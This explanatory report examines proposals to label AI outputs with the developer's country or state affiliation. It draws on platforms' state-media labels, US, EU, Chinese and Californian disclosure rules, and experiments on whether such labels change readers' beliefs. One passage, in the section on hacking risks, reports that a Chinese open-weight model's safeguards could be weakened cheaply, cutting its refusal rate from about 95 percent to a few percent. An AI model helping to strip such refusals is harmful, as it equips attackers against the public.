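# Should AI outputs carry labels of developer origin and state affiliation?

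## What would an origin label on AI say, and where would it appear?

An origin label on AI would name the country of the company that built the system, or the government that stands behind that company. Since 2018, YouTube, Facebook, Twitter and other platforms have put similar notices on news outlets that governments fund or control, and researchers have measured how those notices affect readers' beliefs and habits. According to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report, Chinese models are gaining ground with American companies because they cost less than the leading American ones and perform well enough, and the US government is considering whether to make companies disclose that they use them.

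An AI product such as ChatGPT runs on a *model*, the trained program that takes in a question and writes the reply. Customers know the product's name but seldom the model's, and the company that built the model may be based in a different country from the company that sells the product.

### What the label could say

People who want AI "labelled" often mean an *AI-generated label*, a notice that a machine made the content, whoever built the machine. China requires such labels, and enforcement there intensified during 2026, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). The wording can be identical on pictures from American and Chinese systems, so the label doesn't identify the developer's origin.

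A *developer-origin label* names the home country of the company that built the model, for example "This assistant uses a model from a Chinese developer." It doesn't indicate whether that country's government was involved, just as a "Made in Vietnam" tag doesn't indicate whether the Vietnamese government had any part in making the shirt.

Anyone who posts a *state-affiliation label* is claiming that a government owns, controls or directs the developer. To make that claim honestly, somebody has to look into shareholders, funding, appointments and official orders, and the answer may be a matter of degree. Many readers will take "Chinese model" to mean "the Chinese government's model", so a notice that only names a country can leave them assuming a state affiliation that nobody has checked.

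All of these differ from a *fact-check label*, which concerns whether a particular claim is true. In 2022, Twitter's fact-check labels carried wording such as "False information: Checked by independent fact-checkers" (Betzer, Booth and colleagues, 2025, *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy*). Labels about a source work more indirectly. YouTube's notices on state-funded channels, for example, don't indicate whether a video is accurate (Nassetta and Gross, 2020, *State media warning labels can counteract the effects of foreign disinformation*). Any effect has to come from what the viewer already thinks of state funding and of the state in question. An origin label on AI would also depend on the reader's existing opinions. "Chinese model" above a hotel recommendation is useful only to a reader who already has a view about Chinese models, and that view may not be relevant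 to hotels.

In exchange, source labels offer scale. Fact-checkers have to assess each claim, while one decision about a source covers everything that comes from it, which is why Betzer and colleagues call source labels a scalable alternative. This is attractive for AI assistants, which write far more sentences than anyone could check.

### An example: a travel company's assistant

Suppose that an American travel company wants an assistant to help customers find hotels and change bookings. Training a model from scratch would cost too much, so the company downloads one that a Chinese technology firm has published. The downloaded model is the *base model* for the assistant. It is also an *open-weight model*, which means that its developer has published its weights, the numbers that it learned in training and that determine how it responds. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation,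 describes weights as "parameters optimised during training and fine-tuning". Once the weights are published, anyone can download the model, run it and alter it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, stresses that the developer cannot then recall it.

The travel company then trains the model further on its own booking rules and past customer conversations. Engineers call this fine-tuning, and the result is a *derivative*, a new version that keeps most of what the Chinese firm put in. The company runs it on servers in the United States rented from an American cloud provider, the *host*, so customers' messages do not pass through the Chinese firm. The travel company is the *deployer*, the business that puts the model into a product and offers it to the public.

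A label that names only the developer's country would be the same if the company had instead sent its customers' messages to the Chinese firm's own online service. The privacy question would be very different, though, because the messages would then go to the Chinese firm's computers.

The example is invented, but several real companies are in a similar position. Airbnb's customer service agent uses Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Airbnb told Reuters that it uses "only a limited number of China-origin models", all through approved American providers that keep data separate. The coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Thomson Reuters, the Canadian owner of the Reuters news agency, also uses Qwen. Its spokesperson said it had "substantially retrained" the model to meet its own standards of accuracy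 and neutrality, and runs it entirely on its own infrastructure. All three cases appear in AsiaOne's coverage.

Derivatives are very common. In a report quoted by Fortune (2026), Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, described Qwen as part of the "default workflow" for developers choosing a model to fine-tune. Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, according to the analyst firm Constellation Research, with roughly 180 to 210 more added each day in the first seven months of 2026. Stanford researchers found that 63 percent of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face in September 2025 had a Chinese base model, The Decoder reported.

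The comparison with news works less well here. A video from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, reaches the viewer as RT made it, so one notice about RT covers it. The travel assistant's reply involves a Chinese developer, an American company that retrained the model, an American host and an American brand on the screen. "Made by AI" is true of the reply, but "From a Chinese developer" is true of the base model and less clearly true of the retrained version. If the Chinese firm has private shareholders, whether "state-controlled" is true depends on its dealings with its government, which the travel company may know nothing about.

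### Where the label could go

The company could put the notice in a line under every reply. The customer would see it while reading, and so would a friend who received a screenshot, but someone who copied only the text of the reply would not copy the notice. A customer who sees the same line under twelve messages about baggage allowances will probably stop reading it. For images and documents, the company could also use *provenance metadata*, machine-readable data inside a file that records which system produced it. People usually do not see this data unless an app displays it.

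A single notice on the chat screen, at the top or before the first message, is less of a nuisance. It reaches everyone who uses the assistant, but not people who read its output elsewhere, such as in an itinerary that a traveller pastes into a family email.

The company's website is a third possibility, and the American disclosure plan would use it. Few customers changing a flight will look for a page that lists the company's AI suppliers, but journalists, competitors, investors and legislators will. A notice there puts pressure on the company's reputation but does little to help a customer judge a particular answer.

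The last place is the model's documentation. This could be the technical description that developers publish with a model, or an *AI bill of materials*, which lists the models, data and components inside an AI product. Engineers, auditors and corporate buyers read these documents, but the travel company's customers never will. The notices in the other places still depend on them. If a contractor fine-tunes the Chinese model, renames it and leaves the base model out of the documentation, the travel company may post a false label on its chat screen in good faith.

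### How platforms labelled state media

YouTube went first, on 2 February 2018, when it began showing American viewers a notice beneath videos from broadcasters with government or public funding, with a link to Wikipedia. In its announcement, *Greater transparency for users around news broadcasters* (2018), YouTube acknowledged that the feature would not be perfect. Facebook followed on 4 June 2020 and Twitter that August. TikTok began a pilot in 2022, according to Erlich (2023) in *TikTok's state-affiliated media policy*. In August 2023, Facebook's owner, Meta, extended its labels to Threads, its text-based network, as Rosen (2023) announced in *Raising Online Defenses Through Transparency and Collaboration*.

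| Platform | Began | Wording | Which outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | February 2018 | "[Outlet] is funded in whole or in part by the [country] government" | Those with some government or public funding |
| Facebook | June 2020 | "State-controlled media" | Those wholly or partly under a government's editorial control |
| Twitter | August 2020 | "[Country] state-affiliated media" | Those whose editorial content a state controls through money, political pressure, or control of production and distribution |
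| Threads | August 2023 | "State-controlled media" | As on Facebook |

YouTube based its labels on funding, so they appeared on editorially independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as on propaganda channels. *Look Who's Watching* (Bradshaw, Elswah and Perini, 2023) recounts the heavy criticism that followed. A presenter at Al Jazeera, the Qatari-funded network, complained to the Committee to Protect Journalists that the notice implied the channel was Qatari propaganda. Facebook consulted more than 65 experts and chose editorial control as its test instead, explaining in *Labeling State-Controlled Media On Facebook* (Gleicher, 2020) that looking at funding alone was not enough. Twitter adopted a similar test and exempted the BBC and the American broadcaster NPR by name, but it broke that promise in April 2023 by labelling NPR, shortly before it dropped these labels altogether.

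The change from funding to control made the label fairer to public broadcasters but harder to defend. An adviser to Al Jazeera argued that "state-funded" was a factual finding while "state-controlled" was subjective, according to CPJ's *Tech platforms struggle to label state-controlled media* (2020). AI labels involve the same choice. A label naming the developer's country would be fairly easy to check, like YouTube's funding notice, but it would group together companies that have little in common. A label for state control would be closer to what people worry about, but someone would have to judge which companies are state-controlled and defend those judgements.

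Placement varied as much as wording. Twitter (now X) put small grey text and a podium icon under the account's name, both on the profile and on posts. Facebook showed its label on outlets' pages everywhere, but at first it labelled individual posts only in the United States. Coverage was also uneven. Twitter said it would start with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, but Bradshaw and colleagues note that it labelled only Russian and Chinese outlets. It later extended the policy to 21 countries, according to the list on X's help page.

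Some of these labels came with penalties. Twitter stopped recommending labelled accounts, and Facebook blocked state-controlled outlets from advertising to people in the United States. A fall in a labelled outlet's Twitter audience could therefore come from the label or from the lost recommendations, which makes it hard to predict the effect of a label alone from Twitter's record.

### The case for labels, and the doubts

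Supporters base their case on the reader's right to weigh a source. Gleicher argued that people should know when the news they read may be under a government's influence, and the same reasoning applies to an assistant that answers questions about politics or health. Anya Schiffrin, who studies media and technology at Columbia University, told CPJ that people who do not want regulation have to believe in consumer choice, and that labels promote it. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House select committee on China, welcomed the American disclosure plan and said that Chinese models carry risks even when American companies run them on their own machines.

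A label is also milder than a ban. Meta's advisers told it that most individual stories from state media do no harm and that some contain useful information. Meta also considered the harms of over-enforcement, and chose what Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls a "transparency-first approach". The travel company could likewise keep its cheap model and tell its customers about it.

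People may not notice an origin label. Betzer and colleagues found that most participants in their experiment could not correctly recall Twitter's state-media tags. When the Committee to Protect Journalists asked YouTube, Facebook and Twitter in 2020 whether their labels were educating audiences, all three said they did not track the data needed to tell.

A label may be uninformative even if people notice it. When a company retrains a model before deploying it, as Thomson Reuters says it has done with Qwen, the base model's country may be a poor guide to the retrained version.

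An origin notice may also be unverifiable. A customer cannot tell from a hotel recommendation which base model the service uses, so the notice's accuracy depends on the deployer's records and honesty.

An origin label may also inflame tensions. The Chinese embassy in Washington responded to the American plan by saying that Beijing opposes the politicisation of trade and technology and will "resolutely safeguard" the interests of Chinese businesses.

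## Which labels have been proposed or required so far?

American officials and legislators have proposed several ways to make companies' use of Chinese models public, but as of early December 2026 none of these proposals bound private companies. California, China and the European Union do require labels on AI content, but those labels are meant to keep people from mistaking AI-generated pictures, voices and text for real ones, and none of them names a country.

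### The disclosure plan

On 18 November 2026, Reuters, citing three people, first reported a US plan for website notices about Chinese models. The Treasury Department and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had discussed the plan, which would apply to companies such as Airbnb.

Both offices already had complaints about Chinese developers. In April, OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, accused China of stealing American laboratories' intellectual property on an "industrial scale". In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies that had done so through distillation, which means training a model on the output of a larger one. But the administration had held back from restricting or punishing any of these companies, according to AsiaOne.

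Officials hoped disclosure would make American companies less reliant on Chinese models without restrictions that would annoy industry or Beijing, and while keeping to the administration's general opposition to regulating AI. Reuters described the approach as a "name and shame" campaign. Platforms presented state media labels as help for readers, whereas this kind of disclosure puts pressure on companies. If Airbnb dropped Qwen to avoid bad headlines, the plan would have succeeded even if no guest ever opened the page with the notice on it. The number of companies that changed models would therefore be much better evidence of whether such a rule worked than studies of what readers notice.

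Reuters could not establish whether the plan was gaining support inside the administration, or whether officials would put it through formal rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft rule and takes comments before adopting it. No formal proposal appears to have followed by early December. The timing was awkward because Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen the day after the story appeared and struck a warm tone, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. In Congress, Moolenaar, the China committee's Republican chairman, supported the plan and called disclosure "an important step" in managing the risks of Chinese open-weight models.

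Many of the questions a company's lawyers would ask are still open. "Use" could mean only the assistant that customers talk to, or it could include a tool that staff use to summarise emails, or a model inside software bought from a supplier. A rule would also need to set a minimum level of use. When congressional investigators asked the food delivery company DoorDash about its Chinese models, DoorDash had to set its own minimum, and counted a deployment as "non-trivial" if it cost at least $5,000 in computing and serving.

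As Reuters described it, the plan also applies only to companies, not to the government. Reuters found in September that a federal website was using a Chinese model from Alibaba to help people search proposed regulations.

### The House committees' report

Two days after the Reuters story, Moolenaar's committee and the House Committee on Homeland Security, chaired by Andrew Garbarino, published a joint report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*. The committees had opened their inquiry in April and received documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. According to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), they also examined whether American strategy leaves companies to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. The two Republican chairmen produced the report, which has no legal force.

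In their foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairmen argue that past responses to early warnings about Chinese technology came far too late. In 2012, the House intelligence committee warned that network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Phone carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. Drones from the Chinese company DJI spread in the same way among police departments, farmers and power grid operators, and the federal government did not restrict new foreign-made models until December 2025.

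They think AI models will be harder to deal with than antennas or drones. An engineer can find equipment on a mast and take it down, but a renamed model can pass from one product into another without buyers knowing.

Governments usually trace foreign suppliers through contracts and invoices, but a company that downloads an open-weight model may have neither. Airbnb and DoorDash both told the committees that they had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer and had not paid one. The committees noted that spending figures can therefore be a poor guide to how widely American companies use the technology, according to *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS. The best measure they had was downloads. Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads on the leading website for open models over the preceding year, according to Bot Mutiny's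 *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

The chairmen also fear dependence on Chinese models. They point out that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. The comparison with Huawei is weaker here, because a company that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever the developer does with newer versions. Removing Huawei's equipment took years, whereas DoorDash told the committees that it would need up to six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system and could move most of its other uses almost at once.

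Another part of the case concerns hacking. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal body that tests AI models, identified a recent model from the Chinese company Zhipu as the most capable open-weight model yet released for cyberattacks. Bot Mutiny reports that the model's safeguards could be weakened for an estimated $4,400, cutting its refusal rate from roughly 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent. A label would not help with this, because the danger comes from attackers who download the model knowing what it is. Disclosure is better suited to the chairmen's worries about hidden use and dependence.

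The report makes twelve recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists the main ones, and two of them deal directly with origin:

- a *provenance standard*, meaning a common way to record where a model comes from
- an AI bill of materials, which would help buyers identify the models behind a product and trace their origins

If a contractor had supplied the travel company's assistant, the contractor would have to name the exact version of Qwen inside. If researchers later found a flaw in that version, the travel company would know that it was affected. Without a standard for the entries, one contractor might list the model as "Qwen" and another as "our own proprietary model", and each could defend the answer. Anysphere sold its Composer 2 model under its own name, and the public learned of the Chinese base model only when an independent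 developer identified it. A bill of materials would have revealed the base model to customers only if it had to list what each model was built from as well as the models in the product.

The chairmen propose disclosure for ordinary commerce and bans where they think the stakes are highest. They would bar Chinese-developed models from federal systems and federal contract work, with a narrow waiver process, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure such as power and water. They also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically and support American alternatives. On the day the report came out, they asked Trump to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing resources and to direct agencies to use those developers' products.

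Naming and shaming may work less well without the American alternatives the committees requested. They found that the highest-ranked American open-weight model was tenth in the most recent independent ranking they reviewed, behind six Chinese models. A company that gave up Qwen out of embarrassment would have to use a weaker open model or pay more for a closed one, and the worse those options are, the more embarrassment it may tolerate.

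### A public list of models

The government could instead keep the list itself. Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the China committee, introduced the No Adversarial AI Act in June 2025. The bill would have the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a group of agencies that screens government purchases, identify AI developed by companies from countries that American law treats as foreign adversaries, including China and Russia. The government would publish the list and update it at least every 180 days. Federal agencies could not buy or use anything on it, with exceptions for purposes such as research and counterterrorism. A company could get its product removed by showing that no foreign adversary controls it.

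The bill places no duty on private companies, and customers of a travel website would see nothing new. Its list could still act as an origin label, because a corporate buyer could check a product's bill of materials against it. Officials would also have to justify each entry, so the travel company would not have to decide which models count as adversarial.

A list of individual models would always be far behind, because at the pace Hugging Face saw earlier in 2026, developers would add between 32,000 and 38,000 new Qwen derivatives between updates. A list of developers, or of base models with all their derivatives, would keep up better, but it would also include versions that an American company had thoroughly retrained.

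The administration has already gone further with one developer, the Chinese company DeepSeek. In October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security ordered a ban on DeepSeek's technology in the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The ban does not tell the public which products contain DeepSeek's models.

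### Warnings from the government

The government could also warn people about Chinese models without involving companies. In September 2026, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had proposed a more specific version in June. They wanted the Department of Commerce to publish a national security risk assessment of each advanced Chinese AI system within 72 hours of its release, and the government's cybersecurity agency to issue alerts about such systems. They argued that the government should judge these systems by what they can do, not only by how far they trail American ones. CNAS (2026) also argues that widespread adoption gives the Chinese Communist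 Party leverage even if nobody in Beijing uses it.

An assessment like this would give much more information than an origin label. A business could learn from it that a model writes insecure code or is easy to misuse for hacking, and judge whether that matters for hotel bookings. The government would choose which models to examine based on the developer's country, so an American model with the same flaw would not be assessed under this scheme. The 72-hour limit would also leave little time for testing, and a business might treat a rushed assessment as conclusive.

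In July 2026, people began arguing about whether agencies would issue such warnings. On 16 July, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat every rival on a leaderboard that ranks models' front-end web coding through blind tests by developers. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now heads strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote the next day that he was surprised Beijing still allowed such a capable model to be released with open weights. Ball says he was predicting warnings from American agencies, not recommending them. The difference matters because cheap Chinese models are taking business from OpenAI, so an OpenAI executive who called for official warnings would be asking the government to criticize his employer's competitors.

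American agencies have since published one joint advisory on Chinese developers. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency assessed that six leading Chinese companies had run large distillation campaigns against American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Its accusation of copying is a reason to disapprove of the developers, but the advisory does little to help a travel company decide whether a model is safe to use.

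### Rules that name the provider

Two existing sets of rules require AI content to carry a company's name, though in a place where most people will never look.

California's AI Transparency Act became law in 2024, and legislators later moved its start from January to 2 August 2026. It applies to anyone who creates a generative AI system with more than a million monthly users that is publicly available in California. It covers pictures, video and audio, but not text.

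Each file must contain a *latent disclosure*, which software can read but people cannot see. As far as is technically feasible, the disclosure must give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time when the system made or altered the content, and a unique identifier. The provider must also offer a free tool for checking whether its system made a particular file. It must offer users a visible label too, but they can decline it. A company that licenses its system to others must require them to keep the disclosure working, and must withdraw the licence within 96 hours of learning that they have disabled it.

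Later amendments require large online platforms, from January 2027, to check content for the hidden information and let users see whether it is present and which system made the content. The amendments also bar websites that host models for download, including open-weight models, from knowingly offering systems that don't add the disclosures.

China's measures for labelling AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them with three other government bodies. The measures cover text, pictures, audio and video, and they require two kinds of label. The *explicit label* is a notice users can see or hear that identifies the content as AI-generated. The *implicit label* is stored in the file's metadata and contains a statement that the content is synthetic, the service provider's name or code, and a reference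 number.

Social media platforms in China must check uploaded files for the implicit label and show a visible notice if they find one. They also add their own name or code to the metadata, so it can identify both the company that generated the file and the platform that spread it. If a file has no implicit label but shows signs of AI generation, the platform must mark it as suspected synthetic content.

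A company's name can reveal its country to people who recognise it, as many would with Alibaba. But both sets of rules identify the company that offers the AI service, which may not be the one that trained the base model. If the travel company's retrained assistant also produced pictures and had enough users, the name in their metadata under California's law could well be the travel company's. Under China's rules, the metadata from a Chinese app built on an American open-weight model would name the app's operator. The labels therefore don't show the base model's origin when a company builds on somebody else's model, which is the step that worries the House chairmen.

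California's law also doesn't cover customer messages or computer code. Airbnb uses Chinese models for customer messages, and Anysphere uses them for code.

### Rules that ask only whether AI was involved

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires disclosure of some uses of AI, but it does not require a company name. It began to apply on 2 August 2026, with extra time for some existing systems. Its main duties fall on providers, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market, and on deployers. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with a machine, unless it is obvious, and must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can detect. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, meaning realistic fake pictures, sound or video. They must also disclose AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless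 a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Under Article 50, the travel company would have to tell European customers that they were chatting with an AI, but it would not have to mention Qwen.

Another part of the AI Act comes closer to an origin label. Providers of *high-risk* systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, must give their name and contact address on the system, its packaging or its documents. A buyer who saw an address in Hangzhou would know where the provider is based. But a company that puts its own brand on someone else's high-risk system becomes the provider under the Act and must give its own address. An American bank could therefore replace a Chinese address with an American one without changing the model.

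U.S. Senators Brian Schatz (Democrat) and John Kennedy (Republican) introduced the AI Labeling Act in 2023. The bill would require a clear notice on AI-generated content and make chatbots identify themselves as AI. For pictures, video and audio, the metadata would also have to record which tool made the content and when. The bill falls between the European and Californian approaches because it would require the tool's name but not the name of the company behind it. The name "Composer 2" would have met this requirement, but it gave customers no hint that the base model was Chinese.

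### The measures compared

The American proposals about Chinese models would put disclosures on a company's website, in documents for buyers or on a government list, and none would label individual AI outputs. The rules that apply to individual outputs don't require labels to name the developer's country.

| Measure | Who must act | What they disclose | Who sees it | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
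| Disclosure plan reported by Reuters | US companies that use Chinese models | That they use them | Visitors to the company's website | Under discussion; no formal proposal |
| AI bill of materials and provenance standard | Probably suppliers of AI products; the details would depend on legislation or rules | The models in a product and where they come from | Businesses and agencies that buy it | House chairmen's recommendations |
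| No Adversarial AI Act | The federal government | A list of AI from foreign adversaries, updated at least every 180 days | Anyone; agencies must act on it | Bill |
| September 2026 bill on open models | The federal government | Risks of using Chinese open models | The public | Bill |
| Risk assessments proposed by CNAS | The Department of Commerce | National security risks of each advanced Chinese system | Anyone who reads them | Think tank's recommendation |
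| California's AI Transparency Act | Providers with over a million monthly users | Provider, system, version, time and identifier, for pictures, video and audio | People who use a detection tool; platform users from 2027 | Law, with a start date of 2 August 2026 |
| China's labelling measures | AI service providers and online platforms | Visibly, that AI made the content; in metadata, the provider's name or code | Users see the notice; software reads the metadata | In force since 1 September 2025 |
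| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers and deployers | That AI is talking or made the content | Users see notices; software detects the marks | Law, applying from 2 August 2026 |
| AI Labeling Act | Developers of generative AI | That AI made the content; in metadata, the tool and the time | Users see the notice; software reads the metadata | Bill |

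## Do people notice state-media labels, and do the labels change what they believe?

AI answers do not yet carry origin labels, so the closest evidence on how readers would respond comes from platforms' labels on state media. Two studies of these labels seem to conflict. In 2020, Nassetta and Gross found that YouTube's label could protect viewers from a misleading Russian video if they noticed the label. In 2022, Betzer and colleagues tested Twitter's labels and found that they made no measurable difference to what people believed.

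### What the reader has to do

A tag such as "China state-affiliated media" can lower belief in a false post only if the reader notices it, understands it, and treats the state's involvement as a reason to doubt that particular claim. The tag competes for attention with a headline, a photograph and a row of buttons, and understanding it requires knowing roughly what a state-affiliated outlet is.

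If half of all readers notice a label, half of those understand it, and half of those become more doubtful, only one reader in eight reacts as the platform hoped. A bigger label helps only by getting more readers to notice it.

People can also notice a label and believe it without responding differently to the message. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), participants read messages about policy proposals that were labeled as written by an AI, labeled as written by a human, or not labeled. Of the people who saw a label, 94.6 percent believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how much the messages changed people's views, how accurate people judged the messages to be, or whether people intended to share them. Many readers may not mind if an AI wrote a policy argument, and some may not mind if a Chinese model rebooks their flight.

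### YouTube's notice on Russian videos

Nassetta and Gross recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay. Their first experiment, in April 2020, had 580 participants, and their second, that July, had 1,275. They randomly assigned each participant to one of four videos:

- a beginner's guide to birdwatching, as a comparison
- a clip from the Russian broadcaster RT, with no label
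- the same clip on YouTube, with the platform's own funding notice underneath
- the same clip with the wording of that notice on screen for ten seconds before and after it

In the April clip, an RT commentator argued that the small sum Russian operatives had spent on Google advertising, $4,700, undermined the whole case that Russia had interfered in the 2016 election. The July clip accused elite American media of inventing stories about Russian interference in the 2020 election.

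YouTube happened to redesign its notice between the two experiments, changing a pale grey box to a blue one.

| | April 2020 (grey box) | July 2020 (blue box) |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed a label: YouTube's notice | 38% | 51% |
| Noticed a label: on-screen wording | 75% | 71% |
| Knew RT was state-funded: YouTube's notice | 36% | 51% |
| Knew RT was state-funded: on-screen wording | about 48% | 64% |

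In April, people who saw the clip with the grey notice were no more likely to know about RT's funding than people who saw it without the notice. In July, the blue notice raised that knowledge by 10 points. The researchers attribute the difference to the colour, but the two experiments also used different clips and participants. Republicans, for example, made up 28 percent of the first sample and 44 percent of the second.

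Just over 40 percent of the July participants who saw the unlabelled clip already knew that RT was state-funded, so the blue notice informed about 10 more viewers in every 100 and the on-screen wording about 23 more. Even with the on-screen wording, the most prominent label anyone tested, 36 in 100 still did not know. Some of them had probably let the video run while doing something else. Nassetta and Gross deliberately kept such people in the sample because people watch YouTube that way at home.

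A label can counteract a video only if the video changes what people believe. In April, the unlabelled RT clip changed the beliefs of only Democrats and independents who leaned Democratic. They became less likely to believe reports of Russian interference in 2016 or to think the interference was significant. Republicans' beliefs did not change, perhaps because few of them believed those reports to begin with.

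The evidence that labels protect viewers comes from July, when the unlabelled clip lowered trust in outlets such as CNN and NBC by 5 percent across the whole group. The drop was smaller and only marginally significant (p = .08) when the clip carried YouTube's notice. Trust among viewers who saw the on-screen wording was indistinguishable from trust among those who watched the birdwatching guide.

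The order of these results supports the researchers' view that a label works better when more people take it in. But the evidence is fairly thin, because each group was compared only with the birdwatching group. A statistically significant drop and a smaller one that narrowly misses significance may not differ reliably from each other. Also, the people who saw YouTube's real notice watched on YouTube itself, with recommended videos down the side, while the others watched inside the survey.

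People who saw YouTube's notice about one Russian channel also reported less trust in news from social media in general and in outlets they seldom came across. The notice seems to have made them warier of unfamiliar sources unconnected to Russia. An origin label on one company's assistant could likewise lower trust in other assistants, including trustworthy ones.

### Twitter's tags on Global Times

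Betzer and colleagues also used Mechanical Turk, recruiting 2,555 American participants in May 2022. Each participant read 16 tweets, one at a time, and rated the accuracy of a claim from each on a scale from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate). Six tweets appeared to come from Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper whose name does not suggest a link to China. Only 12.6 percent of participants said they had heard of it, about as many as said they had heard of *The Centennial*, an outlet the researchers had made up. Three of the six tweets were false, including one denying that there had been a genocide in Srebrenica.

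The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups. Three groups saw Twitter's small grey tag, reading "China state-affiliated media", "Serbia state-affiliated media" or just "State-affiliated media". The fourth saw no state tags but a larger blue fact-check label beneath each false tweet, and the fifth saw no labels.

People who saw no labels gave the false Global Times tweets an average rating of 1.92, compared with 1.96 across the three groups that saw state tags. After statistical adjustment, the combined effect of the tags was a rise of 0.031 (95 percent confidence interval −0.028 to 0.091), so the tags may have slightly raised or slightly lowered belief, but they didn't lower it by much. The fact-check labels lowered the average rating by 0.193, to 1.73.

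The state tags did not measurably reduce trust in Global Times, which is surprising because the tags describe the source. They also had no significant effect on ratings of the true tweets. Betzer and colleagues found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans.

The fact-check result depends partly on blunt wording. The researchers used Facebook's phrase "False information" because they doubted that Twitter's own wording worked. In *Trump, Twitter, and truth judgments* (2024), participants rated false election claims by Donald Trump, some of which carried Twitter's "disputed" tags. There was little or no evidence that the tags made the claims seem less truthful. Trump voters who knew a lot about politics were more likely to think the claims truthful when they were tagged.

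At the end of the survey, Betzer and colleagues asked people which labels they had seen. In the three state-tag groups, between 14.6 and 31.3 percent correctly reported seeing only a state-media tag. In the fact-check group, 52.1 percent correctly reported the fact-check label. Across the study, 84.2 percent of participants could pick out from a list a tweet they had read, so general inattention doesn't explain the difference.

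The recall figures are rough. Of the people who had seen no labels, 11.0 percent said they had seen a state-media tag, so some of the correct answers in the other groups must have been guesses. The lowest figure, 14.6 percent, comes from the China group, where the researchers left out one tag by mistake and added a stray fact-check label.

### How much inattention can explain

Betzer and colleagues suspect that the tags failed mainly because people did not see them, and they recommend more visible ones. Their own numbers allow a check on that explanation. If a tag does nothing to people who miss it, then:

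average effect = share of readers who notice × effect on those who notice

Suppose a quarter of readers noticed the tag, and it lowered their belief by 0.193, the average effect of the fact-check labels. The average effect across all readers would then be 0.25 × −0.193, or about −0.05. The experiment would probably have detected an effect of that size, because it lies outside the interval, which stops at −0.028. To fit the interval, the tag could have lowered belief by at most 0.028 ÷ 0.25, or about 0.11, among readers who noticed it. Inattention alone therefore explains the result only if the tag has a fairly weak effect on people who notice it.

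This comparison still overstates the relative effect of the state tags, because 0.193 is an average over everyone in the fact-check group, and only about half of them recalled the label. By the same formula, the fact-check label lowered belief by about 0.37 among people who noticed it, so a noticed state tag had at most 30 percent of the effect of a noticed fact-check label.

The answer depends on how many people really noticed the tags:

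| Share of readers who noticed the tag | Largest fall in belief among them that fits the interval |
|---|---|
| 14% | 0.20 |
| 25% | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.06 |

The 14 percent row shows average recall after a correction for guessing. At that rate, an effect of 0.19 on the people who noticed a tag could just go undetected, but one of 0.37 could not. The true share may be higher, because recall at the end of a survey misses anyone who saw a tag and forgot it, and the published figures leave out people who remembered a state tag along with some other label. If the share was more than a quarter, the effect on people who noticed must have been even smaller.

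A more visible tag would probably do better than Twitter's. Betzer and colleagues point out that Arnold, Reckendorf and Wintersieck (2021) found that a red alert symbol under the tweet reduced belief, and that Moravec, Collis and Wolczynski (2023) found that Facebook's labels reduced engagement only when users noticed them. But if a quarter of readers noticed Twitter's tag and the rest would have reacted the same way, even a tag that nobody could miss would have lowered belief by at most 0.11. That is a little over half the reduction from the fact-check labels, which half of their readers overlooked.

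The experiment may also have missed an effect of the tags because people who saw no labels already rated the false tweets close to "not very accurate", which left little room to lower belief further. However, the fact-check labels did lower belief from the same starting point.

### Readers who trust state media

A label can also increase belief among people who trust state-affiliated media. Before the experiment, Betzer and colleagues asked people how much trust and confidence they had in such media, and a third said a moderate amount or a great deal. In this group, the China tag raised belief in the false tweets by 0.123 and the Serbia tag by 0.125.

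The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it, but the result is plausible. People who have never thought about propaganda may take "state-affiliated" to mean "official", and some Americans may think first of public broadcasters in democracies. In an unpublished study that Betzer and colleagues discuss, Tao and Horiuchi (2023) found that people rated posts as more accurate when the tag named a democratic country.

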